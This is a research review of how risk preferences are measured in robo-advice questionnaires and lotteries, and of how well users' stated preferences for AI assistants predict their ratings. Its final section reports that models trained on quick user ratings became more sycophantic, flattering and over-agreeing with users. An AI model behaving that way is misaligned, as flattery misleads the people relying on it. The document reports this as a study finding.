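In the American survey, reversing the order of the options had almost no effect on answers to questions of fact, such as age or education. If people were tapping the top option without reading, the reversal should have affected answers to every question.

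To compare questions, Yan and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the first option in the original list and 100 is the last. The table shows how far reversing the order of the options moved the average answer.

| Question | Change in average answer |
|---|---|
| How long they planned to invest | 10.7 |
| Largest tolerable loss | 9.1 |
| Expected economic growth | 3.7 |
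| Political leaning | 3.3 |
| Expected stock market return | 2.3 |
| Gender | 0.9 |
| Age | 0.7 |
| Education | −0.2 |

These figures limit how many people could have been tapping blindly. Suppose that a share *p* of respondents always chose the top option. Each of them would score 0 with the original order and 100 with the reverse order, so reversing the options would move the average by 100*p* on every question. About 9% of respondents would have to do this to explain the 9.1-point change for tolerable loss. But the average change for factual questions was only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval reaching about 1.3. This suggests that at most about 1.3% of respondents blindly tapped the top option, which is too few to explain most of the effect.

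Other results fit the idea that the order sways people when they are unsure. The opinion question about whether masks reduce the risk of COVID-19 showed no order effect, perhaps because most people had made up their minds by October 2020. The only factual question with a statistically significant effect was how long people had been investing, which some may have struggled to remember. That effect could also be a fluke, since seven independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive.

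However, the results do not rule out satisficing. Someone who satisfices might read down the list and stop at the first acceptable answer. If she could accept a loss of either 20% or 30%, her answer will depend on which she sees first. She will get her age right in either order, because only one option is true. We would therefore expect people who read the questions but don't search for the best answer to show an order effect only for opinions.

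Yan and colleagues prefer a different explanation, *anchoring*, in which people start from the first figure they see and don't adjust far enough from it. They tried to separate the two explanations using the time each person took to finish the survey. The effect should be stronger among fast respondents if it is caused by people who stop reading early, but weaker among them if it is caused by anchoring, because people who are sure of their answers tend to be both faster and harder to influence.

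The researchers' estimates give little support to their report that the effect was weaker among fast respondents, as anchoring predicts. For opinions, reversing the options moved answers by nearly the same amount in the faster half of the sample (3.8 points) as in the slower half (4.4 points). The difference they report comes mostly from the factual questions, where the change was 1.8 points in the faster half and −1.1 in the slower half. The test therefore doesn't support either explanation over the other. The 1.8 points may even be a sign of carelessness, because we would see the same change if nearly 2% of the faster half tapped the top option without reading.

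In the Chinese trial, eight of the 11 questions asked for facts, and the paper doesn't report the order effect for each question. But almost all the clients in category C1 must have been there because they chose the 4% return with no loss. Only 21 of the 7,141 clients were in C2 or C3, so hardly anyone can have reached C1 through a low total. About twice as many clients chose the no-loss option when it came first, which suggests that the order affected a question about preferences even when people had money at stake.

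### What regulators expect when answers conflict

In the European Union, firms that give personal investment advice must assess whether a product suits the client. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) first issued guidelines on how to do this in 2012 and broadened them in 2018, partly because more firms were automating their advice (*Final Report*, 2022). The 2023 version, *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, explicitly covers robo-advice, including partly automated services.

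Under the 2018 text quoted by Scherer and Lehner, firms should look out for contradictory answers and "contact the client to resolve any material potential inconsistencies or inaccuracies". One of its examples is a client with little knowledge or experience and an aggressive attitude to risk. Ruth would fit this description if she told a European firm that she had never owned a share but would buy a lot more after a crash.

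American regulators give similar guidance. In a 2016 report on digital investment advice, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, recommended resolving contradictory answers. In 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggested that robo-advisors could use pop-up boxes to alert clients to inconsistent answers, or flag those answers for follow-up. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also expects firms to follow up on inconsistent information, under guidelines on digital advice it issued in October 2018.

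A pop-up is cheaper than a phone call but may achieve less, because if Ruth is rushing through the form, she may change whichever answer makes the warning disappear.

Checks for contradictions can also miss a response-order effect. One version of the Chinese questionnaire listed the options for every question from cautious to bold, and the other listed them from bold to cautious. Someone who favoured options near the top would look consistently cautious in the first version and consistently bold in the second. Yan and colleagues suggest asking two questions about risk tolerance, one with the boldest option first and one with it last, and averaging the answers. The errors cancel out if the order affects both questions equally. Randomising the order between clients would correct only the group's average.

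The evidence on whether firms follow the rules is indirect. Scherer and Lehner's program was meant to try every combination of answers, including those of a novice who wants a lot of risk. If the firms returned portfolios for such combinations, they did so without contacting anyone. But the firms may have raised the contradiction later, before opening an account, and the program may have bypassed warnings that a human would have seen.

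BETTER FINANCE posed as clients and rated how suitable the advice was. Seven of the 16 platforms scored the average of 3.5 out of 5, and the best scored 90%. For the third year in a row, BETTER FINANCE reported that several platforms gave advice that seemed inconsistent with the client's profile. It called for more detailed guidelines on questionnaires and suggested that ESMA could make all firms measure risk on the same scale. It did not test whether the platforms noticed contradictory answers.

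Some firms may deal with contradictions through their scoring. At the three German firms where experience mattered most, less experienced clients got safer portfolios. Scherer and Lehner think these firms were anticipating regulators' concerns, since portfolio theory gives little reason to base risk on experience. If Ruth's bold answer was careless, this scoring would partly protect her. But a novice who had thought it over and wanted the risk would also get a safer portfolio than she had asked for, and the firm would not have checked with her which of her answers she meant.

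## When stated and revealed risk attitudes differ, which should be believed?

Ruth's broker could test her bold answer with a bet instead of another question. Suppose it offers her a choice, for real money, between $70 for certain and a coin toss that pays $140 for heads and nothing for tails. Ruth takes the $70. Both options are worth $70 on average, so her choice suggests that she dislikes risk, although she has just told the broker that she would buy a lot more after a crash.

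Her answer on the form is a stated preference, and her choice of the $70 is a revealed preference. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more, because having money at stake gives people a reason to choose what they really want, while they can claim to be bold without risking anything. But when researchers have measured both in the same people, stated preferences have usually been steadier over time and have often matched behaviour outside the experiment better than choices have.

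### One question or a list of lotteries

The best-known stated measure is a single question that Dohmen and colleagues introduced in 2011. People rate themselves from 0 (unwilling to take risks) to 10 ("fully prepared to take risks"). Some versions ask about one part of life, such as finances, career or health.

The best-known revealed measure is a list of paired lotteries, which Holt and Laury made popular in 2002. In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) gave several such lists to 4,282 people in the Netherlands. The table shows four of the ten rows from one list.

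| Row | Option A | Option B | Average payout of A | Average payout of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% chance of €80, otherwise €64 | 10% chance of €154, otherwise €4 | €66 | €19 |
| 4 | 40% chance of €80, otherwise €64 | 40% chance of €154, otherwise €4 | €70 | €64 |
| 5 | 50% chance of €80, otherwise €64 | 50% chance of €154, otherwise €4 | €72 | €79 |
| 10 | €80 for certain | €154 for certain | €80 | €154 |

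Someone who cared only about the average payout would choose A in the first four rows and B from the fifth row on. More cautious people switch later, so the switching point shows how much risk they accept. Bokern and colleagues counted the risky choices in the first nine rows. Someone who cared only about the average payout would make five, and participants made 3.6 on average. To give the choices real stakes, the researchers paid one in five participants, selected at random, for one of their decisions.

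The list also contains its own checks. The last row involves no risk, so anyone who takes €80 over €154 has probably misunderstood the task or stopped reading. Switching back and forth is another warning sign. About 20% of participants did one of these things at least once in their five lists.

### Which measure is steadier?

Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, pooled studies that had measured the same people twice. The correlation between measurements five years apart was about 0.5 for self-ratings and about 0.2 for choices between lotteries, although the lottery figure is very uncertain. Self-ratings were almost as stable over ten years. For comparison, major personality traits have a ten-year correlation of about 0.6.

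People's attitudes can also change over five years, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that a measure is bad. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, used data on 358 measures and 579,114 people to separate real change from random error. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-rated willingness to take risks and 0.25 for choice tasks, some with real money and some with hypothetical amounts. On that estimate, three quarters of the variation between people on a typical task is noise.

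This is surprising, because most of the self-ratings use one question and most of the tasks involve many choices. But steadiness alone doesn't show that people rate themselves correctly, because someone may overstate her courage in the same way each time.

### Do the measures agree?

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. Twenty-two were self-ratings and nine came from choice tasks, nearly all of which paid real money. The rest asked how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

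The average correlation between a self-rating and a choice task was only 0.06. The choice tasks correlated with each other at an average of 0.08, and the self-ratings at 0.20, even though the self-ratings covered areas as different as health and money. Frey and colleagues also ranked all participants from boldest to most cautious on every measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the choice tasks, these averages were barely more spread out than if every task had ranked people at random.

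The average of 0.06 makes the disagreement look worse than it is for a broker, because it includes pairs that nobody would expect to match, such as a reaction time in a traffic test and a questionnaire about ethical risks. In the Dutch study, the general 0-to-10 question had a correlation of 0.23 with the list shown above, which is still low for two measures that researchers often use interchangeably.

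Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Mata and colleagues point out that by "risk" psychologists usually mean behaviour that is rewarding but could do harm, while economists mean a wide spread of possible returns. A smoker who keeps all her savings in government bonds takes a lot of risk in the first sense and little in the second.

Another possible explanation is that simple scores, such as the number of risky choices, are too crude. To test this, researchers fitted standard models of decision-making to people's choices and compared the models' estimates across tasks. According to Mata and colleagues, the estimates agreed no better than the simple scores did.

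Hertwig, Wulff and Mata (2019) conclude in *Three gaps and what they may mean for risk preference* that risk preference looks like a moderately stable trait when people rate themselves, but not when they take behavioural tests. Mata also co-wrote the other three papers that reach similar conclusions, so the four should not count as independent confirmations. The Dutch study comes from a separate group.

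### How much of the gap is error?

Random error would create a gap even if people's stated and revealed attitudes were closely related. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they add to the spread of each measure but not to what the measures have in common. As a result,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between stated and revealed risk attitudes is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.34. With the average reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.39, and an observed correlation of 0.1 would mean a true one of about 0.26.

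Bokern and colleagues corrected for error by measuring most things twice. Write *x* for a person's true risk tolerance and *x₁* and *x₂* for two noisy measurements of it. Let *y* be something that depends on *x*, such as how much the person invests, and let β be the strength of that dependence. If the two errors are independent of each other and of everything else,

cov(y, x₂) = β var(x)

cov(x₁, x₂) = var(x)

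Dividing the first line by the second gives β without the error. An ordinary regression divides by var(x₁), which includes the error, so its estimate of β is too small. The researchers used a method proposed by Gillen and colleagues in 2019, which also swaps the roles of *x₁* and *x₂* and combines the results.

| Pair of measures | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| General and financial questions | 0.62 | 0.94 |
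| Two different kinds of lottery list | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| General question and the list shown above | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Financial question and the list shown above | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The correction brings the two questions into almost full agreement and doubles the agreement between the two kinds of list. But the questions and lists still agree only weakly with each other. Their correlation is 0.39, so one measure accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other.

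The corrected figures for lotteries may still be too low. Participants answered the 0-to-10 questions in two surveys, in May and June 2020, but completed both versions of each lottery task in a single sitting. If someone misunderstood the lists or lost interest that day, both versions would contain the same error, and the method would treat it as part of the person's preference.

Bagaïni and colleagues found a reason to doubt that error is the main problem. If it were, reliable measures should agree better than unreliable ones, but reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. This evidence is weaker for choice tasks because they are all rather unreliable, with average reliability ranging from 0.21 for insurance tasks to 0.33 for investment tasks. If the true correlation with self-ratings were 0.25, we would expect from the formula to observe correlations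 of 0.09 for insurance tasks and 0.11 for investment tasks, a difference that would be hard to detect among so many other influences.

The formula also assumes that people have a true risk attitude. Bokern and colleagues quote a 2014 review of decades of research on lotteries, in which Friedman and co-authors asked whether "the failure to find stable results is the result". If people have unformed preferences about lotteries and work out their answers differently in each task, there is no settled view for the correction to recover.

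### When mistakes look like caution

Random mistakes in a lottery list can also make a person look more cautious, or bolder, than she is. Ann and Beth, two invented people from a paper by Andersson and co-authors, have the same attitude to risk, but only Beth makes mistakes. Suppose Ann chooses the safe option in the first three rows of a ten-row list and the risky one in the other seven. Beth prefers the same options but picks the wrong one 10% of the time. She has seven chances to choose the safe option by mistake and only three to choose the risky one, so she averages 3.4 safe choices and looks more cautious than Ann.

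On a list with different prizes, Ann makes seven safe choices before switching. Beth averages 6.6, so she looks bolder than Ann. If a researcher used only one of these lists, Beth's mistakes would look like a difference in preference.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, showed that this happens with real people. Several earlier studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse. The researchers gave a large sample of Danes both kinds of list. Lower ability went with more risk aversion in one list and less in the other. In a model that let some people make more mistakes than others, ability was related to the number of mistakes but no longer to risk aversion.

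Later research suggests that the link between cognitive ability and risk preference depends on how researchers measure risk preference. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) reports results from two large datasets. Choice tasks showed no link on average, but results varied a lot from task to task. In self-ratings, people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks.

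A broker that used a single list could therefore give customers who are bad with numbers portfolios that are consistently too safe or too risky. Andersson and colleagues recommend combining lists with early and late switching points and modeling the errors. In the example, Ann and Beth both average five safe choices across the two lists, so the biases cancel out. Two lists can also expose random tapping, because someone who taps at random makes about five safe choices in each list, whereas Ann makes three in one and seven in the other.

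### Which measure matches what people do?

Bokern and colleagues compared their measures with official Dutch records of people's savings, investments, debts and self-employment. They also asked how closely participants followed advice on social distancing and handwashing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of the four 0-to-10 questions was related to at least six of the seven behaviours, while each lottery task was related to at most three.

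The table shows how much more likely people were to own investments or be self-employed if they were one standard deviation more willing to take risks, after correcting for error. Overall, 30% of participants lived in households with investments and 35% were self-employed.

| Measure | Owns investments | Is self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial question | 11 points | 9 points |
| Career question | 2 points (could be chance) | 12 points |
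| General question | 5 points | 8 points |
| The list shown above | 2 points (could be chance) | 2 points (could be chance) |

Even the best of these measures predicts an individual's behavior poorly. On these estimates, about 41% of people one standard deviation above average in willingness to take financial risks would own investments, compared with 19% of people one standard deviation below, so most people in the more willing group would still own none.

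The lotteries may have done so badly partly because people misunderstood them. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who had made no obvious mistakes, passed every comprehension question on the first try and rated the instructions 10 out of 10 for clarity. In this group, people one standard deviation bolder on the list were 10 points more likely to own investments, close to the 13 points for the financial question. The estimate for the list is uncertain (roughly 2 to 18 points), and the description of this second analysis no longer mentions adjusting for income and wealth. If those adjustments were left out, that could account for some of the increase. The lotteries also improved little for the other behaviours. Still, the result suggests that a broker may learn more from a choice task when customers fully understand it.

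Smaller studies summarised by Bokern and colleagues found less evidence that either kind of measure is related to behaviour. Among 661 people in Britain, no measure was related to more than two of eight behaviours, and among 760 villagers in Thailand, none was related to more than three of 11. A study of 1,122 Dutch people found no relationship between any of its measures, including the 0-to-10 questions, and any of six behaviours. But it split the participants between five kinds of measure, leaving about 220 people for each. With samples that small, researchers would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

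### Looking back instead of predicting

The Dutch records date from January 2020, months before participants rated themselves. The study therefore shows that self-ratings match people's past behavior, which is easier than predicting their future behavior. Someone who owns shares may call herself a financial risk-taker because she owns them.

In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) found signs that people do reason in this way. They asked 3,493 people in Germany the general question, then asked what they had been thinking about. Most said their own experiences and behaviour, or the consequences of their actions. When asked for specific examples, they mostly described risks they had chosen to take, often in major decisions about money, relationships or work. One example was "buying a horse and never telling your partner". Respondents mentioned investments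 771 times and gambling only 119 times.

Nine readers then tried to guess people's self-ratings from these descriptions, half of which were ten words or fewer. The correlation between the guesses and the ratings was 0.27, so the descriptions contained some information about how people saw themselves. But the participants explained their ratings only after giving them. Wu's participants defended AI responses they had originally rejected, which shows that people can give sensible reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

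If Arslan and colleagues are right, a self-rating is a rough summary of many real decisions, some with very high stakes. A lottery choice reflects a few minutes of thought about prizes that will not change anyone's life. This would explain why self-ratings are steadier, and why they match behaviour even though people can exaggerate without penalty.

It also suggests that self-ratings deserve the most trust when they come from people who can remember facing similar risks. A customer who has invested for fifteen years can remember what he did in a crash, whereas Ruth can only draw on other risks, such as changing jobs or moving to a new city. The 0-to-10 question lets her use those memories, but her broker's question is about a hypothetical crash, so the good results for self-ratings may not apply to it.

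People may also misstate their attitude to risk when they have something to gain. A customer may claim to be bold to get access to riskier products, whereas a survey participant gains nothing by doing so. Arslan and colleagues note that applicants for a job as a financial manager could similarly hide their taste for risk. They add that these applicants could just as easily fake their choices in a typical laboratory task, because so little money is at stake.

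### Choice tasks that measure more

Lotteries may also do badly because they measure the wrong thing. Schneider and Sutter (2026) argue in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that most tasks measure only risk aversion and leave out two other attitudes that matter in daily life.

One is *prudence*, a preference for facing risks when one is better off. Suppose Ruth must accept a coin toss that wins or loses her $1,000, but she can choose whether to take it in a year when she gets a bonus or in a year when she doesn't. If she is prudent, she would choose the year with the bonus. The other is *temperance*, a preference for spreading risks out. If Ruth is temperate and has to accept two separate coin tosses, she would take one in each year instead of both in the same year.

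Economists express these attitudes through a utility function *u(w)*, which describes how much a person values having wealth *w*. A small fair bet with variance σ² changes her expected utility by about

½σ²u″(w)

For a risk-averse person, the second derivative u″ is negative, so the bet makes her worse off. The bet hurts her less when she is wealthier if u″ gets closer to zero as *w* rises, which means the third derivative is positive. This property is called prudence, and temperance corresponds to a negative fourth derivative. Two people can be equally risk averse at their present wealth and still differ in prudence, and one lottery would not distinguish them.

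Schneider and Sutter tested these ideas with 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 at four German schools. The pupils played for real money, scaled to typical pocket money for their age. Like Ruth's bet, the first choice was between 70 "taler" for certain and an equal chance of 140 or nothing. If a pupil took the certain amount, the next certain amount was lower, and if they took the lottery, it was higher. After three choices, the researchers could estimate what the lottery was worth to that pupil. They repeated this for six lotteries in all to work out the shape of each pupil's utility function.

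Prudence was strongly related to how the pupils said they behaved. It was linked to obsessive smartphone use, smoking and drinking, and being overweight, while risk aversion was not. Temperance was related to investment and cautious planning. A standard self-rating question also predicted behaviour better than risk aversion did, because the answers were about as closely related to prudence and temperance as to risk aversion.

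This is good evidence that simple lotteries are part of the problem, rather than revealed preferences in general. But the pupils reported their own behaviour, and a teenager's smartphone use is very different from an adult's pension decisions. The study does not show that a broker would learn more about an adult from 18 careful choices than from one question. A customer who rushes through five questions may give 18 lottery choices even less thought.

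### What a portfolio reveals

A customer's existing investments are real decisions about large sums, so they may look like better evidence than any laboratory task. A summary by the CFA Institute describes a study of 2,374 clients of an Italian bank in 2012 and 2013. The researchers measured each client's risk tolerance with a single self-rating, a validated 13-item questionnaire, and an estimate of how much the client's portfolio could lose. They divided the clients into four equal groups on each measure and looked for clients whose group differed from one measure to another.

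The researchers used the 13-item questionnaire as a tiebreaker. If it matched the portfolio but not the self-rating, they concluded that the client had misjudged their own risk tolerance. If it matched the self-rating but not the portfolio, they concluded that the client was taking too much or too little risk. Clients who knew less about finance, had higher incomes or had no children were more likely to have portfolios that didn't match their self-ratings.

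The questionnaire used as a tiebreaker favors the stated attitude, because it is also a self-report. A client who wants to seem bold may exaggerate both their stated attitude and their questionnaire answers, and the researchers would then conclude that the portfolio was too cautious.

A portfolio can also differ from its owner's preference even though the owner never decided to change it or chose it independently. Suppose someone puts half her money in shares and half in bonds, then forgets about it. If the shares double in value and the bonds stay flat, two thirds of her money will be in shares, and she may seem more willing to take risks than she is. Another client may hold whatever an adviser recommended, or whatever the bank allowed for his risk category, as at the Chinese robo-advisor. The Italian study did not test how many mismatches came from inertia or advice, so a mismatch alone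 is no reason to prefer the portfolio to the client's own answer.

Active decisions are more informative. A client who sells half her shares the day after prices fall has at least made a choice about risk, although she may have needed the money for something else.

### Sorting users into a few classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues, who studied how AI agents should take on their users' attitudes to risk, argue that people's answers to hypothetical lotteries do not predict their actual choices. They propose that an agent start by sorting users into a few coarse classes by self-report, instead of learning a detailed model from each user's preferences. The agent would then refine the classification within each area of life from what the user does.

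The figures on reliability support keeping the classes coarse. In the first Dutch survey, the average answer to the general question was about 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If Ruth answers 8 and the question has a reliability of 0.61, the best estimate of her true position is

5.5 + 0.61 × (8 − 5.5) ≈ 7.0

and the true value probably lies between 5 and 9. An agent could reasonably put her in a bolder class than someone who answers 2, but should not treat her differently from someone who answers 7. A single lottery task would support even less. If she made seven risky choices on the list shown above, a reliability of 0.25 would give an estimate of only 4.4, not much above the average of 3.6.

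Good evidence also supports treating each area of life separately. In the Dutch study, the financial question was the best predictor of investing, the career question of self-employment, and the health question of social distancing. Bagaïni and colleagues found that agreement between two measures depended more on whether they concerned the same area than on whether they were of the same type. Robinhood's agents can book flights as well as trade, and a customer who is comfortable with a 40-minute connection may still hate losing money.

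Refining the classes from behaviour is harder because a few choices are so noisy. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, combining the nine choice measures used by Frey and colleagues would give a reliability of only about 0.44, compared with about 0.85 for their 22 self-ratings. An agent that watches one customer's investing for years might do better, since it would see many similar decisions with real stakes.

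However, the agent would have to separate the customer's decisions from its own. If Ruth's agent buys risky shares because of her two-second taps, her account will soon look like a bold investor's. If the agent then learned from the account, it would treat its own trades as confirmation of her answers. It could learn more from the trades she rejects or reverses, but if she approves everything without looking, her approvals will be no more informative than her original taps.

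The studies of self-ratings, lotteries and portfolios test separate parts of the proposal. None had an agent classify users, act for them and then adjust the classes based on their behaviour, so they cannot show whether the adjustment would bring the agent closer to what users want. A direct test could classify new customers by self-report, adjust the classes based on behaviour for half of them, and compare how often customers in each group undo the agent's trades.

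## Do people know what they want from an AI assistant?

Ruth also uses an AI assistant that answers questions. When she sets it up, she adjusts sliders to show that accuracy matters most to her and creativity least. Over the next week, she gives the longest responses her best ratings. Her ratings seem to contradict her slider settings, much as her choice of the $70 contradicted her bold answer about a crash.

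Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for this kind of gap in the PRISM dataset. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI system be helpful, factual, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and consistent with their own values. Each then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models responded to each opening prompt, and the participant scored every response on a 100-point scale. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

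### What people rewarded

Chen and colleagues compared responses that the same person had scored for the same prompt, so harsh raters and difficult prompts could not distort the results. Other things being equal, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" subtracted 2.1. The survey had no sliders for length, formatting or refusals.

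To test whether people reward what they say they value, the researchers let the weight on each feature depend on the person's sliders:

rating = c + Σ (βₖ + γₖSₖ) xₖ + noise

Here *c* is the starting level for that person and prompt, xₖ is how much of feature *k* the response has, and βₖ is the average weight people give that feature. Sₖ is how important the person said the matching attribute was, compared with the attributes on their other sliders. If people reward what they say they value, γₖ should be positive.

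Averaged over the seven attributes, γ was 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). By this test, the sliders barely predicted the ratings.

### Poor insight or poor measures?

However, the features were crude measures of the attributes. For "factual and informative", the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, so a response saying that Napoleon won at Waterloo in 1715 would score well despite being wrong. Participants had also rated their favourite response on each attribute. The count was almost unrelated to how factual they found the response, but they did find longer responses somewhat more factual. Ruth may therefore reward long responses because they look accurate to her.

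Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other measures of the same attributes. The first combined all 12 text features in whatever way best predicted people's perceptions. The second used no text features, only other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. With this measure, for example, they tested whether people who prioritised creativity gave higher scores to responses from models that others found creative.

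| Measure of each attribute | Average γ |
|---|---|
| One text feature, chosen to match the survey's wording | 0.08 |
| All text features, weighted to predict perceptions | 0.42 |
| Other people's opinions of the model | 0.93 |
| Other people's opinions of the model on a different attribute | −0.06 |

The researchers weigh four explanations for this pattern, which may all be partly true:

- **Limited self-insight.** People may not know what sways their ratings.
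- **Measurement mismatch.** The text features may not capture what people mean by words like "factual".
- **Averaging and general quality.** Opinions averaged over many raters contain less noise than a word count, and they may partly reflect which models are good at everything.
- **Context.** People may want different things on different occasions. Length, for instance, was worth 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones.

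The evidence for a mismatch is fairly strong, because the sliders predicted ratings much better once the measure was closer to what people perceive. General quality can't explain the whole improvement, because then opinions on the wrong attribute would have improved the predictions too. But the attributes are hard to separate, since models rated highly on one were usually rated highly on the others (the average correlation was 0.92). People may also have limited insight into what they want, since even with the best measure, stronger priorities changed ratings by less than one point in 100.

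Careless use of the sliders can't be the main explanation for the low γ, although it would also produce one. If most people had moved the sliders at random, their priorities would not have predicted ratings under any measure. When the researchers excluded the tenth of participants who had given the most different scores to pairs of responses from the same model, γ rose only from 0.09 to 0.14, a change well within the margin of error.

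### Asking for shorter responses

Participants could also write feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues applied word-matching rules to this feedback and found that 7% of people had asked for shorter responses at least once and 24% had asked for longer or more detailed ones. The more often someone asked for shorter responses in their other conversations, the less their ratings favored longer responses. This also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations.

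The researchers estimate that someone who asked for shorter responses in one of five other conversations would still rate a response one standard deviation longer about 4 points higher, compared with the usual 5.6. The request and the ratings can be consistent, because a person can find some responses too wordy and still prefer 80 words to 50. The median response in PRISM had only 57 words, so a longer one might have had room for an example.

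The rules missed about four in five requests, and about a quarter of the messages they flagged were not requests. Oddly, requests were not clearly linked to the ratings in the conversation they were about. These results also don't prove that specific questions work better than broad ones, because participants raised length themselves after reading several responses, whereas they had set the sliders before seeing any. A slider for length might have worked as well as the written requests, but PRISM didn't have one.

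### Urgent emails and difficult ones

People may also misjudge when they want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one in each pair they would rather have an AI system help them answer. The 16 emails covered every combination of urgent or not urgent, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and with a routine or unusual request. Each person made 15 choices, for a total of 750.

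The researchers used these choices to estimate a strength π for each email, where the chance of choosing email *i* over email *j* is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Strength correlated at 0.60 with the effort of writing a reply and at about zero with urgency. But when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so participants considered them almost equally important. The correlations also come from only 16 emails, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

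An average of zero could also result from two opposite effects cancelling out. Among urgent emails, people wanted more help with routine requests than with unusual ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps a deadline makes people glad to hand over the weekly report but keen to deal with a crisis themselves. If so, participants were right that urgency mattered to them.

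The researchers then tested how well simple rules predicted the 750 choices. A rule based on the participants' rankings was right 57.7% of the time, one that weighted all four factors equally 58.9%, and one based on their choices 61.3%. The rule based on choices predicted 27 more choices correctly than the rule based on rankings. The rankings rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, a bigger difference than their near-tie justifies. The rule based on choices also had an advantage, because its weights apparently came from the same choices it was predicting.

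Still, people seem to have overstated urgency when looking back. They mentioned it in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but 66% of people mentioned it in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and so come to mind easily, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to write it". All the choices were hypothetical, and nobody received a draft, so the study can't show which emails people would actually hand over.

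### Writing instructions or making choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested people's written instructions to an AI agent. Their 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices, and participants could earn a bonus based on its decisions.

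| What Claude received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The last row shows that words can convey these preferences almost as well as choices do, but people found it hard to write the right words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Carelessness doesn't explain their difficulty well, because everyone had passed a comprehension quiz and the researchers had removed six people with useless instructions, such as "select A".

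Participants also had to decide whether an agent should use their instructions or their choices. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate option, which is not clearly better than chance. This result is consistent with the evidence that self-ratings match real-life risk taking better than lotteries do, since these lottery choices were only used to predict more lottery choices.

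### How much does it help to know the person?

Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two responses a person would score higher. A model that treated everyone alike predicted 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding a person's sliders did not help. The most useful personal information, such as written requests about length, added only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike added 1.11.

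People can still want different things. The researchers estimated that the weight on length averaged 0.23 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. But six conversations, the typical number per person, are too few to identify who those people are. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02.

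*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation in September 2025 on 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in the original PRISM study. In 2023, each had written a short description of how an AI system should behave. When shown their descriptions again, 92% agreed that they still reflected their preferences, although the share who used AI language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

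Asking people whether they still agree with an old description is a lenient test of stability, because agreeing is easier than writing the same description again. When Kirk and colleagues let people edit their descriptions, 47% did, though most of the changes were small. A description can also stay the same for years because it is too general to go out of date.

The participants then talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. Two had received further training on the ratings from 2023. One of these learned only from the pooled ratings, while the other also learned a short numerical code for each person.

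| Version | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings, with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written profile of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on everyone's ratings, and tuning the model to each person added only 1.5 points out of 100. When participants ranked the four versions after longer conversations, the two trained models ranked too closely to tell which one people preferred.

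Response length explains much of the poor result for written profiles, so that result is weaker evidence against stated preferences than it appears. The version with a profile gave the shortest responses, and each extra 100 characters in a first response raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. Some profiles also contained only demographic facts, such as age and job. The models were small by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of what people write about themselves.

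### When quick ratings reward flattery

Training on ratings also changed how the models treated people. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model grade the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained versions scored 0.50 points higher for *sycophancy* (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 points higher for giving specific content instead of platitudes.

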